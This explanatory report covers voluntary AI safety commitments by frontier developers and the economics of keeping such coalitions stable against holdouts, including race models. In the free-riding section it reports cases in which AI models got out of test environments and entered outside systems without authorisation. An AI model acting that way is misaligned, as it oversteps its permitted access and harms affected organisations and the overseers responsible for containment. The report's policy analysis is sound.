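# Designing AI safety commitments that stay stable when some competitors refuse to join

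## What AI companies have promised, and who has stayed out

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a company's public promise to take safety measures that the law does not require. The company may promise to test a model before release, to hire outside auditors, to report accidents to a government, or to hold back a model it considers too dangerous. In this report, restraint means any such measure that has a downside for the company, including slower development. Most commitments concern frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build AI models at or near the most capable level.

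AI companies have been making safety promises for only a few years. In July 2023, the Biden-Harris Administration announced an early example, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, in which seven companies promised to test the security of their systems before release, partly with help from independent experts. The administration said it would also pursue legislation. Since then, companies have made most of their joint promises at meetings convened by governments or, in one case, by a king. In 2026, some companies said they would slow development if their rivals did the same.

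In this report, a signatory is a company or country that accepts a commitment, and a holdout is a competitor that could accept it but refuses. Holdouts matter even to a company that intends to keep its word, because restraint places a burden on signatories that holdouts avoid, and some companies' safety policies allow them to do less when a rival does less.

### The four joint commitments

Four joint commitments made between May 2024 and December 2026 cover most of the frontier developers in the West and a few in China.

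| Commitment | Contents | Signatories | Notable absentees | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework with limits on risk; in the extreme case, do not build or release the model | 16 companies at first, 20 later, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI | Alibaba, DeepSeek | Voluntary |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor, a board committee | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft, all developers outside the US | Voluntary; "morally binding", according to President Trump |
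| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Shared evaluation methods, disclosure of risks, shutdown mechanisms, incident reporting | Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI; six states on the first day | Google, Meta, xAI, the US, China | Voluntary |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | Ten principles for AI that serves people and stays under human control | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, among others | Press reports do not name Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer | Voluntary, no penalties |

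The Seoul commitments go furthest on paper. Each company promised to publish a framework stating what level of risk it would treat as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company chooses its own level, which weakens the promise. The frameworks were due by February 2025, yet METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted only twelve companies with a published framework that year, compared with twenty signatories. This report therefore uses the word "coalition" only for the signatories that carry out what they signed.

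The White House accord is narrower and more concrete. President Trump and six companies signed it on 29 September 2026 under the title *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI, so the title does not refer to machines far beyond human ability. The four points are also known as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", the name that Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, uses. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes what each company is to set up, and LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, gives the dates that the companies and the White House's AI task force agreed in December:

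1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to keep models from breaking into outside systems. Due by 31 January 2027.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds. Due by 31 December 2026.
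3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls. Due by 31 December 2026.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the control teams and from both sets of auditors. Due by 31 January 2027.

It is a little odd that the auditors must be in place a month before the controls they will check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the same end-of-year date for auditors, but lists SpaceX where the September reports list xAI, which Elon Musk also runs.

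The accord creates no new regulatory requirement, as Mascellino notes, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but knows of no consequence for a company that misses one. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding", which seems more accurate. The dates still have some value, because from January 2027 anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. The auditors' findings are harder to obtain, because the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish.

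The Paris Call has a fuller public text. France's President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting, and his office, the Élysée, published the declaration as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories agree to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and to share warnings about serious incidents. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to having mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use, but the text leaves open when they must use them. The promise to support independent evaluators is weaker still, because it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

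Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, and points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. The text contains no thresholds, penalties or deadlines, and nothing in it depends on who else signs. It relies on whatever firm standards national authorities establish or recognise.

Even the list of signatories changed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names ten companies and six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch government published its version a day later. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra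 Leone and the United Kingdom, omits Sakana AI without explanation, and adds "verification" to the areas where the signatories want quick results. The Canadian page describes the statement as still open to new endorsements, which may explain the added states but not the missing company.

The Dumfries House Principles are the loosest of the four. King Charles III brought AI leaders together in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that works on transatlantic dialogue, ran the confidential talks that followed. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) includes "prudence at the frontier" and human accountability among the themes, and states that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. According to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), the principles carry no penalties,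 though critics could later cite them against the companies. The names in the table come from the BBC, as cited by LaCasse. Ditchley's own announcement lists companies whose people took part, including Amazon, rather than signatories.

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that appear in all four rows. A company's absence from a row does not always mean that it refuses to accept restraint. Google stayed out of the Paris Call less than six weeks after agreeing to outside audits at the White House, so it cannot object to outside scrutiny in principle. Microsoft joined the Paris Call but had not agreed to the White House audits. The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

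Chinese developers are harder to classify. Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI accepted the Seoul commitments, but no Chinese company signed the White House accord or the Paris Call. The accord was between an American president and American companies, so DeepSeek and Alibaba were outsiders to it and hardly holdouts in the strict sense. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of safety commitments through a Chinese industry association in December 2024. Still, none of this gives an American signatory much reason to expect that a Chinese rival will bear the same burdens at the same time.

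### Why restraint by one company benefits its rivals

Economists call something a public good when nobody can shut others out of its benefits and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Clean air is the usual example, and much of AI safety also qualifies. If a developer holds back a model that would help criminals write malicious software, hospitals and banks are safer, and so are the developer's competitors, who give up nothing. An accident at one company can also expose the whole industry to public anger and hasty laws, so each company benefits when the others are careful.

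Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden. A holdout can do this in good faith. It may sincerely want the industry to be careful but see that it would bear the burden of its own caution while others got most of the benefit.

Free riding is less of a worry when a safety measure benefits a company enough to be worth adopting alone. Mascellino links the accord's language on hacking to a run of embarrassing disclosures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. Companies have reason to prevent such incidents even without an accord. The six signatures on the accord therefore show that the companies will accept controls and audits that partly protect themselves, but they are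 little evidence of whether those companies would delay a profitable model for everyone's sake.

### Two games: the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another, has two simple models of this situation. In both, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to restrain themselves. Each cell in the tables below lists A's result first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

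Suppose there are two developers, A and B, and a developer that exercises restraint lowers its own payoff by 3 but gives both developers a safety benefit of 2. If both exercise restraint, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only A does, A gets 2 − 3 = −1 and B gets 2.

| | B restrains | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. A does better by 1 without restraint, whatever B does. It gets 2 instead of 1 if B restrains itself, and 0 instead of −1 if B does not. The same is true for B, so both end up with 0, although both would prefer the 1 they would get if both restrained themselves. A developer that signs a promise still gains 1 by breaking it, unless penalties, lost reputation or retaliation reduce its payoff by more than 1. Repeated competition can provide some of that deterrence, because a developer that expects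 to face the same rival for years may fear how the rival will respond. This works only if the rival notices the breach and the race lasts long enough for it to respond.

If instead a single careless developer is enough to cause the disaster that both fear, the safety benefit, say 4 for each, arrives only when both restrain themselves. Restraint still lowers a developer's own payoff by 3.

| | B restrains | B does not |
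|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| **A does not** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

This is the assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each developer prefers to cooperate if the other does. If one developer restrains itself, the other gets 1 for doing the same and 0 for cheating. But if B is not going to restrain itself, A is better off not doing so either. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, a good one in which both restrain themselves and a bad one in which neither does. Which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

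The expectations have to be quite strong. If A thinks B will restrain itself with probability *p*, restraint is worth 1 × *p* − 3 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 to A on average, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds three quarters. Restraint is harder to justify with more players. If A has four rivals, each independently 90 percent likely to restrain itself, and the benefit depends on all of them, the chance that all four do so is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. That is below three quarters, so A should stay out even though it trusts each rival fairly well. If one rival declares that it won't join, the chance falls to zero.

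The remedy depends on which game the companies are in. In an assurance game, it may be enough to give each company good reason to believe the others will act, and a well-written promise can do that. In a prisoner's dilemma, that belief does not help, so someone has to change the payoffs with a penalty, a payment or a cheaper way to comply.

Public statements don't show whether AI companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. A company in an assurance game would honestly say "We will slow down if the others do", but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could just as easily say it in the hope that its rivals will slow down first. The type of game probably also depends on the safety measure. Sharing warnings about a new kind of attack looks like an assurance game, since it requires little sacrifice and works best when everyone takes part. Delaying a product that would have earned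 billions looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma.

### Three treaties for comparison

Governments have been dealing with holdouts for decades, and three environmental treaties provide most of the evidence.

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and to restrict trade in them with countries that did not join. Every UN member eventually joined. The parties have eliminated about 99 percent of the chemicals the protocol covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level around 2040.

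In the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, industrial countries accepted binding limits on their greenhouse gas emissions, averaging about 5 percent below the 1990 level, while developing countries, including China, accepted none. The United States signed but never ratified, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011. The countries that stayed in met their targets, some by buying credits from abroad, but world emissions kept rising.

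Under the Paris Agreement, a 2015 climate treaty, each country sets its own target and is expected to submit a new one every five years. Nearly every country joined, though the United States left in 2020, came back in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Together, the pledges are still too weak to hold warming to the agreed limits.

These treaties are a useful comparison because no world government can make a country ratify a treaty or stop it from leaving, so the agreement has to give each country a reason to join and a reason to stay. AI developers are in much the same position when they compete across borders. Congress could turn the accord's four points into law for every company in the United States, which the accord says may eventually make sense, but American law can't control how fast a laboratory in Hangzhou trains its next model. The Seoul commitments resemble the Paris Agreement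 in design, with each party setting its own limit. Neither the Seoul text nor the Paris Call contains anything like Montreal's restrictions on trade with outsiders.

AI commitments differ from climate agreements because a company that refuses to join can overtake the signatories. A country that refuses to cut its emissions weakens the efforts of the others without cancelling them, because a tonne of carbon dioxide that Norway does not emit stays out of the air whatever other countries do. If careful AI developers slow down and a careless one keeps going, the careless one may end up with the most capable model, and the most dangerous system in the world would then belong to a company that had made no safety commitments.

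## How large a coalition holds together without enforcement

Even if holdouts only free ride and never overtake anyone, a coalition can fall apart because each member might do better outside it. Since the 1980s, economists have worked out how many members a coalition can keep when no court or government enforces their promises, first for price-fixing cartels and later for environmental treaties. In the simplest models the number is small, often three. Under other assumptions it can be much larger, so the number for an AI coalition depends on which assumptions fit the industry.

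### Two conditions from cartel theory

The basic tool comes from *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983), which studies an industry where some firms form a cartel and hold back output to raise the price. The other firms sell as much as they like at the higher price, so if all firms have the same costs, outsiders always earn more than members. In 1950, the economist George Stigler had noticed the same thing about mergers, writing that the organiser of a merger gets from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

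It might seem that every member should therefore leave. But when a firm leaves, the smaller cartel holds back less output and the price falls. A member should compare its present profit with what an outsider would earn after the departure, which is usually less than outsiders earn now. This comparison gives two conditions for a stable coalition of *k* members:

- **Internal stability:** no member gains by leaving. A member of a coalition of *k* gets at least as much as an outsider would get beside a coalition of *k* − 1.
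- **External stability:** no outsider gains by joining. An outsider beside a coalition of *k* gets at least as much as it would get as a member of a coalition of *k* + 1.

An agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. D'Aspremont and colleagues prove that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has at least one cartel that meets both conditions. If firms join one at a time for as long as the next firm gains by joining, the process ends when no outsider wants to join. The last firm to join gained by joining, so it has no reason to leave, and because the firms are identical, neither does any other member. The stable cartel may still be small. In the paper's worked example, a stable cartel has exactly three members in any industry with at least four firms.

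The two conditions cover joining and leaving but not cheating. Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, lists compliance as a separate requirement, because a country can sign a treaty and then break it. The models in this section make the optimistic assumption that members comply.

### Ten identical developers

Suppose ten developers (*N* = 10) are each deciding whether to adopt a safety measure. Adopting it costs a developer *c* = 3.5 and gives every developer, including itself, a benefit of *b* = 1. A developer that adopts it alone loses 2.5, so without an agreement nobody does.

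The game has two stages. First, each developer decides whether to join the coalition. Then the members jointly choose whatever gives them the highest combined payoff, while each outsider considers only its own payoff and does not restrain itself. When one member restrains itself, the *k* members together gain *kb* and lose *c*, so the coalition acts only if *kb* ≥ *c*. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 3.5, three members would do nothing because they would gain 3 and lose 3.5, but four would restrain themselves because they would gain 4.

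| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

A coalition of four is stable. If one of the four leaves, the other three no longer find restraint worthwhile and stop, so the leaver gets 0 instead of 0.5. A fifth developer stays out because it would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 as a member and gets 4 as an outsider. No larger coalition is stable. For example, if one of ten members leaves, the other nine carry on. The leaver saves 3.5 and loses only the 1 that its own restraint brought it, so it goes from 6.5 to 9.

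The stable size is thus the smallest whole number at or above *c*/*b*. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, derive this result for countries that cut pollution. The four members bring the total to 26, or 40 percent of the 65 possible if all ten joined. Every developer would be better off with full membership than with no agreement, but full membership is unstable. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, therefore treat an agreement's profitability and its stability separately.

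Even the coalition of four may never form, because a developer that joins alone changes nothing and gains nothing. Karp and Simon assume that a party joins when it is indifferent. Without that assumption, coalitions of zero, one and two also pass both tests, and the developers can get stuck at one of those sizes.

The model also does not predict which four will join. Each of the ten would rather be one of the six outsiders, who get eight times as much as the members. Barrett (1995), in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, acknowledges that it is not obvious how countries would reach such an outcome when each prefers to be outside. Real developers might each wait for another to join first.

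The stable size also rises with the cost of restraint, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

| Cost of restraint | Stable size | Total at the stable size | Total if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 35 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Without enforcement, a member stays in a coalition only if its departure would make the others abandon restraint. A group of ten competitors will therefore all join only when restraint requires so much sacrifice that nine members would abandon it and even ten gain almost nothing. When restraint requires little sacrifice, two members are enough to make it worthwhile, and the other eight can benefit without joining.

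### When restraint comes in degrees

Developers can adopt many safety measures to varying degrees. A developer can test a model for a week or for three months, and the third month probably costs more in lost sales than the first week. In a second standard model, the benefit still grows in proportion to total restraint, but each further unit of restraint costs a developer more than the one before.

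Let *q* be the amount of restraint a developer chooses. It costs the developer *q*²/2, and each unit gives every developer a benefit of 1. (Scaling the cost or benefit multiplies all payoffs by the same factor, so it does not change who joins.) One more unit then costs *q*, so an outsider, which counts only its own benefit, stops at *q* = 1. A member counts the benefit to all *k* members and stops at *q* = *k*.

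A member that leaves cuts its restraint from *k* to 1 and saves (*k*² − 1)/2. It loses *k* − 1 because it no longer benefits from that part of its own restraint. The other *k* − 1 members now count one beneficiary fewer and each cut their restraint by one unit, so the leaver loses another *k* − 1. It stays if

2(*k* − 1) ≥ (*k* − 1)(*k* + 1)/2,

which simplifies to *k* ≤ 3.

| Members before one leaves | The leaver saves | The leaver loses |
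|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 49.5 | 18 |

At most three developers join, whether there are five in total or two hundred, and the third is exactly indifferent between joining and staying out. A coalition of ten would not hold because each member does so much that it would save a great deal by leaving, while the other nine would cut their own effort by only a tenth in response.

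In the FAO report, Barrett gives an example in which ten countries have a total payoff of 38,000 without an agreement, 57,200 with the stable coalition of three, and 200,000 if all ten cooperate. The coalition of three therefore achieves about 12 percent of the possible gain. Karp and Simon give a formula for this share, 12(*N* − 2)/(*N*(*N* − 1)²), where *N* is the number of parties. The share falls quickly as the group grows, from about 67 percent with four parties to 45 percent with five, 32 percent with six and a tenth of one percent with a hundred. Three committed members can thus achieve a fair amount of the possible gain in an industry of five companies, but almost none of it when a problem involves every country in the world.

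### Large coalitions and small gains

Two early papers on environmental treaties made this pessimism standard. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used one model of the kind above and another in which countries deal with each other repeatedly. In both, when many countries share the resource, an agreement adds little to what they would do anyway. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, found that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. If countries could commit themselves in some way, members could use part of their gains to pay outsiders to join, and could even bring in everyone. Without such commitment, each paid recruit makes an existing member easier to do without, and that member leaves.

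Barrett's first model can produce large coalitions, but mainly when cooperation offers little gain. Osmani and Tol (2006), in *The case of two self-enforcing international agreements for environmental protection*, restate it with ten countries and find a stable coalition of five. The total payoff is 7,255 with no agreement, 7,279 with the coalition of five and 7,377 with full cooperation. The coalition therefore achieves only about a fifth of the possible gain, and even full cooperation would raise the total payoff by less than 2 percent.

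Five can join here partly because the coalition moves first. The order of moves makes no difference in the two earlier models, because an outsider there exercises the same amount of restraint whatever the others do. Order matters when restraint has diminishing returns, meaning that the first units prevent most of the harm, because an outsider then does more when it sees others doing less. A coalition that announces its level first can exploit this by holding back and leaving outsiders to fill the gap, which it can't do if everyone chooses at the same time.

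In Osmani and Tol's example, moving first makes coalitions larger because it lets members shift some of the burden onto outsiders. In a coalition of three, each member does 5.5 units of abatement and each outsider 9.6, so members are, unusually, better off than outsiders. This attracts a fourth member and then a fifth. In a coalition of five, each member does 9.7 units and each outsider 7.7, and a sixth country would lose by joining. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, in *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, reach a similar conclusion with more general cost and benefit curves. They find that moving first makes coalitions much larger only where countries would choose nearly the same targets on their own.

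Real treaties have far more than three members. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, reports that the average environmental agreement has 25 countries and that more than three quarters have over five. This is partly because many treaties require little. Finus reports that by 2004, 186 parties had joined the climate convention, which set no specific limits on emissions, but only 38 countries had originally accepted limits under the Kyoto Protocol that followed it. The few studies he found on the effects of treaties suggest that countries cut pollution by roughly as much as they would have without them, even under the original Montreal Protocol. The models explain Montreal's later success poorly because they leave out its trade restrictions and its financial help for developing countries.

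### What can hold a larger coalition together

Karp and Simon trace the limit of three to an assumption that the cost of each additional unit of restraint rises by at least as much as it did for the unit before. If the second unit costs 1 more than the first, for example, the third must cost at least 1 more than the second. Costs need not follow this pattern, especially when a measure comes in a cheap version and an expensive one.

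Suppose the ten developers can also choose a light measure, such as testing by their own staff only, which costs the developer taking it 0.65 and gives every developer 0.6. The full measure still costs 3.5 and gives 1. Moving from light to full costs each member another 2.85 and gives every member another 0.4, so a coalition makes the move only if it has at least eight members. With eight, each member gets 8 − 3.5 = 4.5. If one leaves, the other seven fall back to the light measure and the leaver gets 7 × 0.6 = 4.2, so it is better off staying. A ninth developer would get 5.5 inside and gets 8 outside, so it does not join. The total payoff for all ten developers is 52, twice what the coalition of four achieved.

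This is encouraging but very fragile, as Karp and Simon say of their own examples. A coalition of two that uses only the light measure is also stable, and its total is just 10.7, so the light measure could leave the industry worse off than before. A small change in cost can also destroy the coalition of eight. If the light measure costs 0.75 instead of 0.65, seven members are enough to justify the full measure, so the eighth can leave safely. The coalition of seven is not stable either, because each member gets 3.5 by staying and would get 3.6 by leaving, so only the coalition of two remains stable.

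Asking less of members can also make a larger coalition stable. In the model where restraint comes in degrees, members choose their effort as if each other's benefits counted as much as their own. *International Climate Action* (Harstad, 2023) lets them count the others' benefits at only a fraction *w*, and finds that the largest stable coalition is then about 1 + 2/*w*. Full weight gives three members, half weight gives five, and a weight of two ninths gives ten. At each of these sizes a member does exactly 2 units more than it would alone, so a lower weight brings in more members without reducing what each one does. With ten developers, lowering the weight to two ninths raises the captured share of the possible gain from 12 percent to about 40. But once ten members have joined, each would gain if they all did more. If outsiders expect them to do so, the coalition shrinks back to three.

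Real companies also differ from one another. Barrett notes in the FAO report that differences make it easier to see who will join, because some parties have more to gain. But Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, a survey of the field, concludes that they often make the stable coalition smaller. Suppose one of the ten developers gains 3 from each restrained developer, perhaps because it has the most to lose from an accident, while an ordinary developer gains 1. Together the two gain 4 from each unit of restraint, enough to justify the cost of 3.5. If both act, the high-gain developer gets 6 − 3.5 = 2.5, but the ordinary one gets 2 − 3.5 = −1.5 and will refuse unless the other pays it.

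So far, we have assumed that a developer that leaves expects everyone else to stay. Harstad's survey also covers models in which parties anticipate the further exits that would follow their own. With the original ten-developer numbers and no way to rejoin, this foresight makes a coalition of eight stable. If one member left, the remaining seven would not hold together, and exits would continue until four were left. The first to leave would end up with 4 instead of 4.5. This works only if members expect the whole chain of exits. A company that expects the other seven to find a way to stay together will still leave.

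*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) presents a model in which large coalitions can form. Countries cut emissions and invest in clean technology over many periods, and the coalition decides how long its agreement lasts. When the agreement limits emissions but leaves investment to each country, every country invests too little when a negotiation is near. Each expects the others to ask more of a country with a lot of clean technology, because it can cut emissions cheaply. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and a long agreement avoids it.

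Suppose one country refuses to join at first. If the others care enough about bringing it in, they sign a short-term agreement and wait for it. Meanwhile they invest too little, which increases pollution for everyone, including the country that refused. The prospect of this harm can persuade it to join at once. If the agreement also set investment levels, a short-term agreement would not cause this harm, so a country would lose little by refusing, and no more than three would join. Leaving investment out of the agreement can therefore keep more countries in it.

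Harstad's lecture notes on the model, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, show how much the size of a coalition depends on two numbers. One is δ, the weight countries give to the next period compared with the present one, and the other is *x*, the cost of clean technology compared with the cost of consuming less energy. When *x* is larger than δ, a country joins only if the coalition has at most 3 + 2δ/(*x* − δ) members. With δ = 0.8 and *x* = 1, the limit is eleven, so if there were ten countries, all of them could join. With *x* = 2, the limit is four. The other members must also be willing to wait for a country that stays out, but in both cases that condition allows twenty or more members.

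The result has other weak points. Coalitions of two and three remain stable alongside the large one, and if the parties fix the length of the agreement in advance, at most three can join, as before. Harstad's 2024 survey also reports that the large coalitions disappeared when Eichner and Kollenbach changed the model's timing so that short agreements caused no hold-up problem. However, *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (Kováč and Schmidt, 2019) produces large coalitions from delay alone. In that model, a single refusal delays the long-term deal, and countries join to avoid the wait. For the hold-up problem to arise in AI, developers would have to neglect safety research because a well-prepared company would face stricter limits later. That is conceivable, but safety research also makes products more reliable, so companies have other reasons to do it.

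### Which assumptions suit a handful of AI developers

The small number of frontier developers fits these models well. A member stays only because its departure would change what the others do, and one departure matters more among six companies than among 190 countries. D'Aspremont and colleagues find no stable cartel in an industry of countless tiny firms, because no single firm's exit changes the price.

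Other assumptions of Barrett's model fit AI development badly. Osmani and Tol list several: all parties are identical, each knows what the others stand to gain, everyone can observe each party's restraint immediately and at no cost, and one party's costs do not depend on what another does. AI developers differ widely in revenue and capability. Much of what they do happens inside their own data centres, where rivals can't see it. And a company that delays a model may lose customers to one that does not, so its costs depend directly on who else has joined, even before anyone overtakes it.

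The models also usually allow only one agreement, which may make their predictions for AI too pessimistic. If the ten developers form two separate groups of four, each concerned only with its own members, every member gets 8 − 3.5 = 4.5. If one member leaves, its own group stops restraining itself but the other continues, so the leaver gets 4 and is better off staying. Eight developers now restrain themselves instead of four, and the total is again 52. Osmani and Tol likewise find that two agreements do far better than one when there are few countries and the damage is high. An American group and a Chinese group could work this way without a joint treaty, if each were large enough to justify its own members' restraint.

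The ten-developer example also assumes that each of the four members is pivotal, meaning that the whole agreement would lapse without it. If one leaves, the other three stop because continuing would leave them worse off. Written commitments such as the Paris Call often lack any such response. If the remaining companies kept their word, a company that left would still benefit from all their restraint without having to restrain itself.

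## How much restraint a coalition can afford while a rival keeps going

In the ten-developer example, a holdout benefits from the safety that others provide without taking anything from them, but in a race it also gains at their expense. If Anthropic delays a model by three months, some of its customers will go to a rival, which can spend their money on its own next model. A coalition therefore has to work out how far it can slow down before the holdout overtakes it.

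Climate economists call a milder form of this problem carbon leakage, in which emissions rise in some countries when others cut theirs. A country that burns less oil and coal makes both cheaper for everyone else, and some of its factories may move to places with laxer rules. Michael Hoel showed in 1991 that, even without those effects, other countries may cut less because further cuts bring them less benefit. This usually cancels only part of the original cut. But Hoel also found that an early cut can change the terms of a later treaty enough to raise total emissions.

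Leakage, in which holdouts respond to others' restraint by speeding up, makes a coalition harder to start. Suppose it cancels a quarter of the benefit, so that each restrained developer gives all ten developers 0.75 each instead of 1. Four members would together gain only 3 from each member's restraint, less than the 3.5 that member gives up, so the coalition needs a fifth member before it will act. If leakage passes about 61 percent, even nine members won't act while the tenth developer holds out. Leakage above 100 percent would mean that restraint makes the world less safe. That is unusual for carbon but conceivable for AI, because a careless company that takes the lead may be more dangerous than the careful one it replaces.

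### Total effort and the weakest link

The harm a holdout does also depends on how individual efforts combine. With greenhouse gases, only total emissions matter. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described the opposite case, an island where each landowner builds the sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so the lowest wall determines how safe everyone is. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, and the assurance game is an example.

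Many AI risks probably lie between the two. The last column below assumes that each unrestrained developer has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a serious accident and that restraint reduces this chance to zero.

| Restrained developers, out of ten | Protection if total effort counts | Protection if the weakest link decides | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
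| 4 | 40% | 0% | 26% |
| 9 | 90% | 0% | 5% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In the last column, partial participation helps a good deal, as long as the holdouts are no more reckless than the companies that joined.

Open-weight models come closest to a pure weakest link, because once one company has published a capable hacking tool, it hardly matters how carefully the others guard theirs. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that users can then remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw the model.

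Even here, restraint by the nine can gain time for defenders. If careful developers reach a dangerous ability first and let defenders use it to find weak points in their own systems, the defenders have until the holdout catches up to fix them. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as this kind of preparation time. How much time a coalition can gain depends on the race.

### Two models of a race

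*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

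Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety (*s* = 1) if that exceeds 1. With five teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

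The paper also solves the cases where each team knows its own capability and where everyone knows everything. Its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | *μ* | *e* | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

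"Racing to the Precipice" models an AI race in which the risk of disaster rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. The risk falls as *μ* increases, because skill then matters more to winning than cutting corners on safety does. Surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

When all teams have full information, the level of safety the leader can maintain without being overtaken depends on its lead in capability, Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is its enmity toward the leader. It therefore gives up only if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can maintain a safety level of up to 0.2 under full enmity (*e* = 1), or up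 to 0.4 if enmity falls to 0.5.

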